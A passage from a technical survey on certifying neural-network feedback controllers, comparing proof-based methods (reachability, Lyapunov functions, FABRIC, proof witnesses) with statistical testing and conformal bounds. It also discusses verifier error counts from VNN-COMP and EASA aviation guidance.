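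For the main track in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 verdicts that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox produced 55 of them. It relies on sampling, and its developers describe its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The other six tools produced 7 such verdicts and 11,673 correct ones, or about one per 1,700 correct ones.

The count depends heavily on how the organisers treat rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a claim on one machine and satisfy it on another. When they accepted violations to within a tolerance of 0.000001, the total rose from 62 to 495, and the other six tools' share rose from 7 to 58. But the tolerance changes the claim, so a correct proof of the original claim can still count as an error. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but no longer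 counts against a tool that proved the claim.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 1,135 incorrect verdicts or missing counterexamples on the main track. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 of them, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. Five of the 13 tools had none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written by an AI model from plain-language instructions).

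These figures count false proofs and missing counterexamples together, so they may overstate the number of false proofs. They may also understate it, because a false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a violation. Two of the benchmarks in 2025 addressed this by using problems with known answers. Every claim in SoundnessBench is false, but the violations are hard for a gradient search to find, so a "verified" result probably means a bug. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks.

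A certifier can test a tool in the same way, by giving it a controller with a known defect. For instance, no sound tool can verify the running example's defective controller. Checking the result with a second tool also helps, but less if the two share code. CROWN-Reach and α,β-CROWN both use the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could cause errors in both.

### Witnesses that a theorem prover can check

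Another way to guard against bugs is to have a complicated program find the proof and a simple, trusted one check it. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) state that nobody has formally verified a zonotope reachability tool, and that proving such highly tuned code correct would take too much work to be practical. They instead check the tool's results with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

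The central check is whether the zonotope after one control period lies inside the one at its start, which extends a safety proof for that period to all later ones. Suppose the inner zonotope has centre c and generators G (the columns of a matrix), and the outer one has centre b and generators H. A witness is a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

HΓ = G and Hβ = b − c,

where the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together sum to at most 1. Any point c + Gλ of the inner zonotope then equals b + H(Γλ − β). The row condition keeps every entry of Γλ − β between −1 and 1, so the point also belongs to the outer zonotope.

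In the running example, the zonotope method encloses the next state in 0.2e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. With H = 1, β = 0 and Γ = (0.2, −0.25, 0.25), the absolute values of the entries of Γ sum to 0.7. This is less than 1, so the witness is valid and the enclosure lies inside [−1, 1].

In larger cases, a linear program finds the witness. Searching with exact fractions would be orders of magnitude slower, but floating-point solutions satisfy the equations only approximately. Hellwig and colleagues therefore allow HΓ to differ from G by up to a small ε, provided that the row sums stay below 1 − ε‖H⁺‖, where H⁺ is a matrix with HH⁺ = I. This margin is large enough to correct Γ so that the equation holds exactly. To check the witness, the prover converts the numbers to fractions and only has to multiply, add and compare them. If a bug in the search produces a bad witness, it fails this check.

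The two case studies, a double integrator and a jet engine, do not yet complete this chain. Hellwig and colleagues checked containment by looking at plots, although they note that their theorem would give a formal proof. Their printed error bound for the double integrator is about a millionth of a metre per second, but their model allows disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second, so the proved bound appears to apply only to the undisturbed plant. They also certify control envelopes, which list the permitted commands for each state, rather than neural networks. Using an envelope for a neural controller still requires proving that the network's commands stay inside it, or blocking those that don't while the system runs.

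### Continuous and sampled feedback

A proof can also be correct but apply to a different control loop from the one that needs certifying. For example, the ARCH tool immrax falsified the single pendulum benchmark under continuous feedback, although the other three tools verified the sample-and-hold version.

Continuous feedback can reduce the state more slowly than sampled feedback, as in the running example. The continuous plant there moves at the rate a(x + 5u), with a = ln 1.2. If the command u = −x is set once and held for one second, the state shrinks to 20% of its initial value. If the command updates continuously, it weakens as x shrinks, and 48% of the initial value is left after one second. The claim "|x| is at most 0.3 after one second" is therefore true for the sampled loop and false for the continuous one.

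The opposite error is more dangerous. With u = −2.3x, the continuous loop converges quickly, but the sampled loop becomes x(k+1) = −1.1x(k), so x changes sign and grows in magnitude by 10% at each step. A continuous-time Lyapunov function would correctly prove that the continuous loop is stable, but the controller would still fail in practice. Simulating the sampled loop would show the problem within a few steps.

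Sasaki and colleagues give contradictory results for immrax on the attitude control benchmark. They mark it as falsified in their table but write in the text that immrax verified it. The other three tools report it as verified. Sasaki and colleagues also name attitude control as a case where continuous feedback can change the outcome. Anyone who needs this result should rerun the published code.

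### What the plant model leaves out

Simplifying the plant can turn a false claim into a true one. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the claim covers every acceleration a pilot may choose in response to an advisory. Some tools can't handle all the choices, so the rules allow a simplified pilot who always picks the middle one or always the worst. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify the claim with the middle choice and find a violation with the worst one. JuliaReach was run only with the middle choice and reports "verified". That result is correct for the simplified pilot, but the original claim is false.

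People can also make mistakes when they write the claim down. Sasaki and colleagues give the advisories in feet per second, such as "Climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. They presumably meant feet per minute. The competition still distributes its specifications as plain text, so each team has to write its own code for them.

The standard remedy for an inaccurate plant model is to add a bounded disturbance to it. In the running example, the loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.2x(k) + w(k), where w can take any value in [−W, W] at each step. The claim that |x| stays at most 1 remains true for W up to 0.8, but the zonotope method, whose bound is 0.7 without a disturbance, can prove it only for W up to 0.3. The state is no longer guaranteed to converge to 0, only to approach the interval [−1.25W, 1.25W].

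The disturbance term can also account for a wrong coefficient. If the plant's factor is really 1.3 instead of 1.2, the error is 0.1x, so W = 0.1 covers it as long as |x| is at most 1. The bound must hold throughout the region the proof covers, and the modeled disturbance must be able to vary as the real one does. In the ARCH unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach models the disturbance as an unknown constant, which would cover a steady bias but not gusts.

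Delay is harder to cover in this way. If each command in the running example arrives one step late, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − x(k−1).

With no command waiting at the first step, a run that starts at 1 goes to 1.2, 0.44, −0.67 and −1.25, and keeps oscillating without settling. Both original claims are false. A disturbance term cannot restore the proof, because the delayed command can differ from the intended one by more than 0.8. The model has to include the delay, for example by adding the waiting command to the state.

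All the proof methods and testing in simulation depend on the plant model. Engineers can look for model errors by recording real runs and comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. A difference larger than W shows that the certificate's assumption is false, often before the system violates the claim.

### Measurement error

A controller acts on an estimate of the state, which may be wrong. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) model the estimate as the true state plus an error within fixed bounds. They combine the sensor, estimator and controller into one closed loop and let an adversary choose both the error and any outside disturbance at every moment. They then use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute how close the loop comes to failure from each state in the worst case.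 According to Hellwig and colleagues, this computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

For a simple controller, such as a linear one, Lin and colleagues can compute the worst error exactly, so this step adds no conservatism. For a neural controller, they use a network verifier to bound each command over all estimates possible at a given state. The adversary can then choose any combination of commands within those bounds. Even if the network always brakes when it turns sharply, the bounds may allow a sharp turn without braking. Lin and colleagues state that the conservatism depends on how far these bounds exceed the network's real commands, and that tighter shapes or more computation can reduce it.

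In the running example, with a measurement error e of size at most E, the next state is 0.2x − e, so the loop stays within [−1, 1] for E up to 0.8. Bounding the command separately at each state proves this for the whole range of E, because there is only one command and the network is linear over the range of estimates in the critical cases. A single zonotope for the whole initial set gives a bound of 0.7 + 1.5E, which proves the claim only for E up to 0.2, a quarter of the true tolerance.

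When a proof assumes a bounded error, engineers have to know the bound in advance, and for a camera they usually estimate it from data. Lin and colleagues write that the assumption loses no generality, because engineers can always choose a bound large enough for every error that occurs in use. This is true in principle, but a bound estimated from data may be too small. If 4,603 independent test images all give errors within the bound, then with 99% confidence fewer than 0.1% of such images give errors outside it. Over 50 control periods, this still allows up to 5% of runs to include an image whose error is outside the bound. The proof remains valid, but its conclusion is only as certain as the estimate of the bound.

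### Tests on real hardware

Tests of the finished system avoid many of these problems. The real robot has the same rounding errors, delays and sensor errors in testing as in use, and nobody has to write down equations for the robot. If 4,603 independent trials all succeed, then whatever the physics, the binomial bound from the section on testing gives 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1%.

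However, the bound assumes that future trials come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose a car fails in 1% of runs on wet roads and never on dry ones, and 1% of the test runs are on wet roads. Its overall failure probability is 0.01%, so it has a 63% chance of passing all 4,603 trials. If 40% of runs are on wet roads in autumn, the failure probability rises to 0.4%, four times the certified limit, even though the car and its controller are unchanged.

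If no condition becomes more than M times as common as it was in testing, the failure probability grows by a factor of at most M. Here M is 40, so the certificate would still guarantee a failure probability below 4%. But if the controller meets a condition that never occurred in testing, such as snow, M is infinite and this argument gives no bound. A proof with a disturbance term does not depend on how often each disturbance occurs, so it would still cover snow if the assumed bounds on tyre grip include the grip on snow.

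Repeating trials on a single robot creates a similar problem. If every trial uses the same car with new tyres, 4,603 successes are strong evidence about that car but little evidence about a fleet with worn tyres. To notice such a shift, engineers have to record the conditions of each test run and continue recording them during use.

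## Choosing and combining the methods

Five questions, asked in order, usually narrow the choice to one or two methods. A quick search for violations should come first.

1. Is there a plant model that the engineers trust because they have checked it against recorded runs? Without such a model, a certificate has to rest on data from the real system, as with the robot that cores apples. If only one part lacks a model, such as the camera, a statistical bound can stand in for that part.
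2. Does the claim cover a finite horizon or all future time? Tests, enclosures and exact sets suit a finite horizon. Convergence for all time normally needs a Lyapunov function. If the state only has to stay bounded, an enclosure that lies inside an earlier one is enough.
3. How many state variables are there, and how many have an uncertain starting value? Lyapunov proofs slow down sharply with each added variable. For large regions, α,β-CROWN took about 4 s with two states and 21 hours with four. Enclosure tools have verified a quadrotor with 12 states, but six of those started at exactly zero. The number of test runs doesn't depend on the dimension at all.
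4. Which activations does the network use, and how many neurons does it have? Exact methods need ReLUs, a piecewise affine plant and few unstable neurons. Enclosures and branch and bound also accept tanh and sigmoid. The closed-loop tools in the ARCH competition have handled at most about a thousand neurons.
5. Is a probability acceptable as the answer? If so, about 4.6/p runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p. If not, and the earlier answers have ruled out every proof, nobody can certify the controller as it stands. The engineers then have to simplify it, weaken the claim, or add a simple backup controller that they can prove safe.

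Enclosures are the clear choice for the cruise control benchmark because the plant has equations, the claim covers 5 s, four starting values are uncertain, and air drag rules out exact methods. All four tools in the 2026 competition verified the claim in under four seconds.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Conservatism | What drives the cost | What failure to prove means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
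| Statistical testing | Failure probability below a bound, for one distribution of runs | Even a perfect controller gets a bound of 4.6/N after N runs | The required failure probability | A failing run is a real violation; with too few runs, the bound is too weak |
| Intervals | Every start, up to the horizon | High, because the command loses its link to the state | The number of pieces of the initial set | Usually loose bounds |
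| Zonotopes, linear bounds, polynomial zonotopes | Every start, up to the horizon | Moderate, but can grow at every step | Unstable neurons, control steps and pieces | Loose bounds or a real violation |
| Exact sets | Every start, up to the horizon | None | The number of linear pieces | Time ran out |
| Lyapunov function | Every start in a sublevel set, for all time | The proved region is usually smaller than the true one | State variables, and neurons in V and the controller | This V failed or the verifier ran out of time; the loop may still be stable |

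The next table applies the methods to the running example. The defective controller has the extra term 8000 · ReLU(x − 0.9998) and violates the safety claim when x starts above 0.9999.

| Method | x stays in [−1, 1] for 10 steps | x converges to 0 | Defective controller, same safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,603 random runs | Failure probability below 0.001, at 99% confidence | No answer | Passes with 79% probability |
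| Intervals | Unknown, bound 2.2 after one step | No answer | Unknown |
| Intervals, four pieces | Verified, bound 0.7 | No answer | Unknown |
| Zonotope | Verified, bound 0.7 | No answer, but the bound is 0.028 after 10 steps | Unknown, bound 2.3 |
| Exact sets | Verified, bound 0.2 | Proved by working backwards | Falsified |
| V = x² | Verified | Verified | Fails on [−1, 1], but proves safety for starts within 0.99985 of 0 |

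Random testing is the only method in the table that can pass the defective controller, but it is also the only one that an engineer could apply to the physical system without knowing the factor 1.2.

### The case for proof and the case for testing

Li and colleagues argue in their tutorial that testing alone cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical controllers need. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, though they acknowledge that industry relies on sampling because it scales.

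Statistical testing alone is impractical when the required failure rate is very low. Aviation authorities usually require catastrophic system failures in large aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing at 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

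The argument for testing is that proofs apply to a model, which can leave out real effects. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that physical models of cameras and laser scanners miss effects such as reflected rays. Learned image generators capture more of these effects, but they are hard to verify in a closed loop, and it remains open whether they represent the real environment well enough. An error in the model can make a proof worthless, as the one-step delay in the previous section did. One real run from x = 1 would expose that delay, but further verification of the wrong model would not. On this view, a failure probability below 0.1% for the real machine is more useful than certainty about a small model of it.

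Both arguments are sound. The choice between them depends on whether the greater danger is a rare failure that the tests miss or a model error that the proof does not cover, and measurements can often settle this for a given application. The proof deserves more weight if the model's errors on real runs, recorded in all the conditions the controller will meet, stay well below the disturbance bound assumed in the proof, while the tests deserve more weight if the errors exceed that bound even occasionally.

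The choice of method also depends on the required failure rate. A robot arm can complete 4,603 trials, which is enough to certify a rate of one in a thousand but far too few for one in a billion.

In some applications, neither testing nor proof is sufficient. If a car that steers by camera may fail at most once in a billion hours, testing would take more runs than anyone can perform, and a proof would need a complete plant model, which does not exist. For such a system, the realistic option is to limit where it operates and let a simpler, formally verified controller override it.

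### From an enclosure into a region of attraction

An enclosure can carry the loop from a large initial set into the smaller region that a Lyapunov proof covers. Engineers can join the two as follows:

1. They prove the Lyapunov conditions on a sublevel set S around the target.
2. They compute enclosures from the initial set, one control step at a time, and check each against the unsafe set.
3. After each step, they compute an upper bound on V over the enclosure.
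4. As soon as this bound shows that the whole enclosure lies in S, they stop. Every run has then entered S and converges from there.

In the running example, the Lyapunov proof with V = x² covers the whole initial set, [−1, 1]. If it covered only [−0.1, 0.1], we could still use the zonotope bound to show that every run from [−1, 1] is in the proved region by step 7, because the bound is 0.118 after six steps and 0.082 after seven.

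Combining methods helps more in the two-state example from the Lyapunov sections. There, the check with V = x₁² + 100x₂² certified only 26% of the box in which both variables lie in [−1, 1]. Because the system is linear, zonotopes can represent its reachable sets exactly. After five steps, every run from the box has x₁ within 0.66 of zero and x₂ within 0.032, and V is at most 0.53. This is far below the certified level of 7.25, so the whole box belongs to the region of attraction. During those steps, x₁ can reach 2.5, and a safety claim would have to allow for that.

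A reachability proof and a Lyapunov proof must describe the same closed loop to be combined. A Lyapunov proof for continuous feedback can't extend a reachability enclosure computed for sample-and-hold control. If the Lyapunov proof excludes a small set around the target, the combined proof excludes it too.

### Working from both ends

FABRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification) splits the horizon between two computations. The forward one starts from the initial set and covers most of the steps, and the backward one starts from the goal or the unsafe set and covers the remaining few.

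The backward sets must err in opposite directions for safety and reaching claims. For safety, the tool needs an outer set, which contains every state that might reach the unsafe set, and the forward enclosure must avoid this outer set. For reaching, the tool needs an inner set, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal, and the forward enclosure must lie inside this inner set.

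In the running example, forward zonotopes alone can't prove that the system reaches the goal of |x| at most 0.01 within 10 steps, because their bound is still 0.028 after 10 steps and first falls below 0.01 after 13. The states that reach the goal two steps later are exactly those in [−0.25, 0.25]. The zonotope bound is 0.24 after four steps, so four forward steps and two backward ones prove the claim.

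For real networks, working backwards is harder than working forwards. Akinwande and colleagues encode one turn of the loop as a mixed-integer program and find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the loop can enter the target. These values define an outer box, which is often very loose. They run the program again with that box as the search domain, and repeat until the box stops shrinking. For an attitude controller with six state variables, this reduced the box's volume by a factor of about 200. To find an inner set, their most successful method samples the outer box, keeps the states that land in the target, and fits a box inside the region they span. A forward computation then has to confirm that every state in the inner box reaches the target.

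The FABRIC paper compares FABRIC with the same team's earlier forward method on three plants from the ARCH competition, using ReLU controllers the team trained itself. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controllers. One run of the forward method settles both claims, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward only, both claims | FABRIC, reaching | FABRIC, safety |
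|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For both claims together, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the unicycle, but took twice as long on attitude control and nearly eight times as long on TORA. The unicycle result is surprising, since only 3 of the 50 steps ran backwards. Either the last few forward steps took most of the time or the two runs grouped their steps differently. Akinwande and colleagues split the steps between forward and backward by hand and leave an automatic choice to future work. For now, FABRIC seems worth trying mainly when a forward proof of a safety claim is slow or fails near the end of the horizon.

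### Statistical bounds inside a proof

When only the sensor lacks a model, engineers can measure its errors and use a reachability tool to analyze the rest of the system. In the running example, suppose the controller acts on x + e, where e is an unknown measurement error.

1. The engineers record many runs of the closed loop and note the largest error in each.
2. Conformal prediction turns these numbers into a threshold that a new run's largest error stays below with 95% probability. Suppose this is 0.15.
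3. The reachability tool treats the error as a disturbance that can take any value in [−0.15, 0.15] at every step. The zonotope bound on the next state is then 0.7 + 1.5 · 0.15 = 0.925.
4. This is below 1, so any run whose errors stay within the threshold satisfies the claim. With at least 95% probability, a new run does.

A single threshold can be too pessimistic if the errors depend on the state. Suppose they reach 0.3 when |x| is at most 0.5 but only 0.05 elsewhere. Using 0.3 everywhere gives a bound of 1.15, so the proof fails. With a separate threshold for each region, the bound is 0.8 in the inner region and 0.25 in the outer one, and the proof succeeds. The allowed 5% has to be split between the two thresholds, for example 2.5% each.

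Geng and colleagues automate this idea. They use a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by recombining and mutating them, to choose where to cut the state space and how to divide the 5% among the regions. The runs used to choose the regions must be different from those used to set the thresholds. The tool Verisig then computes the reachable sets.

The first test was Mountain Car, a simulated car too weak to climb a hill without first rolling back to gain speed. One network estimates the car's position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels, and another, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, controls the car. Of 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, 500 were used to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the thresholds and 2,000 to test them. The comparison method sets a separate threshold for each time step instead of for each region.

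| Method | Total width of the sets | Largest width at one step | Test runs within the thresholds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions, best version | 9.50 | 0.434 | 95.2% | 96 hours |
| Four regions, best version | 5.25 | 0.166 | 95.2% | 111 hours |
| Seven regions, best version | 4.36 | 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Thresholds by time step, best version | 5.51 | 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

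With seven regions, the sets were 21% narrower than with the best time-based thresholds, but computing them took five times as long, because a set splits when it crosses a border between regions and the tool has to follow each branch separately. Geng and colleagues report dividing the initial interval into 200 pieces of width 0.0001, which would cover only a fifth of it, so one of the two numbers is presumably a misprint.

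The second test was a simulated one-tenth-scale car that used a laser scanner to take a corner. Its controller is a simple rule that always steers fully left or fully right, so only the perception is neural. The gain over time-based thresholds was small. Across the versions tested, the smallest total area fell from 2.469 to 2.456 m², and the greatest proved distance from the walls rose from 20.0 to 21.0 cm. Merging similar branches helped more. Following at most 100 branches instead of 500 cut the time from 336 to 109 hours and left the proved distance unchanged. With only 25 branches, the distance fell to 9 cm.

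The combined guarantee is that the whole run stays inside the computed sets with at least 95% probability over the random start and perception errors. It doesn't cover every start, and it cannot be stronger than its statistical part. As with other textbook conformal bounds, the 95% is also an average over the calibration data the engineers might have collected.

Plain testing gives a much tighter bound on the failure probability from similar data. If 2,000 runs all avoid the walls, the failure probability is below 0.23% at 99% confidence. But the proof from the combined method covers every sequence of errors within the thresholds, including sequences that never occurred in the recorded runs. Engineers can also check the sets against a new obstacle without collecting more data.

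### When the plant is unknown

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply the same approach to a plant whose equations are unknown. They train a network to predict the next state, then run it repeatedly to predict a trajectory. Conformal prediction bounds the difference between the predicted and real states at each step, which gives bands around the trajectory. If the bands avoid the unsafe set, they count the starting state as verified. They also train the controller to keep the bands narrow and outside the unsafe set, and lengthen the prediction horizon as training succeeds.

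They calibrated the bands on 1,000 trajectories, allowing 10% of runs to leave them, and then checked 2,000 new starts. If a fraction v of the N starts is verified, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ) or more,

where α = 0.1 is the allowed share of runs outside the bands and δ = 0.05 is the allowed chance of an unlucky sample of starts. With these settings the bound can't exceed 0.83, even if all 2,000 starts pass. If the 1,000 calibration runs were all safe, simply counting them would put the probability of a safe run above 0.997 at 95% confidence.

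The theorem also assumes that the bands hold with 90% probability from every start, while conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over random starts. Adding the two failure probabilities instead of multiplying the two success probabilities avoids the assumption. When all the starts pass, this lowers the bound only from 0.829 to 0.826, which matters little for good controllers, but the drop would be larger at v = 0.5.

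Ma and colleagues compared their method with five other ways of training safe controllers in seven simulated settings, including a cart-pole, lane keeping and drones. On the cart-pole, their guarantee lasted at least 50 steps (2.5 s), while no other method gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the drone tasks, two of the other methods also produced controllers with long safety guarantees, but those controllers had learned to keep the drones almost still. A safety certificate should therefore come with evidence that the controller performs its task. Ma and colleagues' method also assumes that the controller observes the state perfectly, so a system that relies on a camera would need a separate bound on the camera's error.

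### Checking learned reachable sets

When a system has many state variables, a network can learn an approximate reachable set, but it may misclassify unsafe states as safe. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) statistically check such a network in a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables in total. The network estimates the states from which one drone can safely overtake the other.

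The check draws 158 pairs of neighbouring starting states, simulates both with the same commands, and records the largest separation within any pair at each step. If a simulated run keeps a safety margin large enough to cover this separation, its starting state counts as certified. During the race, a second procedure samples states near the edge of the certified region to enlarge it. The learned controller flies the drone in certified states, and a planner based on the drones' equations of motion steers it back towards the certified region from elsewhere.

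Smith and colleagues state that the check wrongly certifies an unsafe state with probability at most 10%, at 99.9% confidence. Their sample size appears to support this only for one time step at a time, but the certificate relies on the separations at all 30 steps together. If the separations count as 30 adjustable parameters in the scenario bound from the section on testing, 158 samples bound the probability at about 30%.

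Another limitation, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge, is that the bound applies to randomly sampled states, not to those the drone reaches in flight. Their controller succeeded more often than the alternatives over 500 simulated starts. However, each decision took 126 ms on average, longer than the 100 ms control period, and the planner, which has no guarantee, ran in 38% of the steps. The check is useful for deciding when to trust a learned controller, but it is too weak to certify one.

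### What aviation guidance asks for

In a 2026 discussion paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states that an AI-based system must perform its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The evidence should include requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring, configuration control, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA also expects controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and checks that the data are representative.

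The list includes robustness testing but does not specify a verification method. A reachability or Lyapunov proof could serve as verification evidence if its initial set and disturbance bounds match the declared domain. It would not replace the data controls or the monitoring, which address the assumptions behind the proof.

EASA's detailed rules are still a proposal, which the agency published for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking builds on the agency's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

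EASA's level 1 means AI that assists a person, and level 2 means AI that works together with one. A network that controls an aircraft without human supervision fits neither level well. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. It also reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. Reinforcement learning, which produces many neural controllers, is neither supervised nor unsupervised, so an applicant with such a controller should ask EASA whether the framework applies.

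The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have also worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aeronautical products, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. An applicant should ask the certifying authority which edition, if any, it recognises before planning tests or proofs around the standard.
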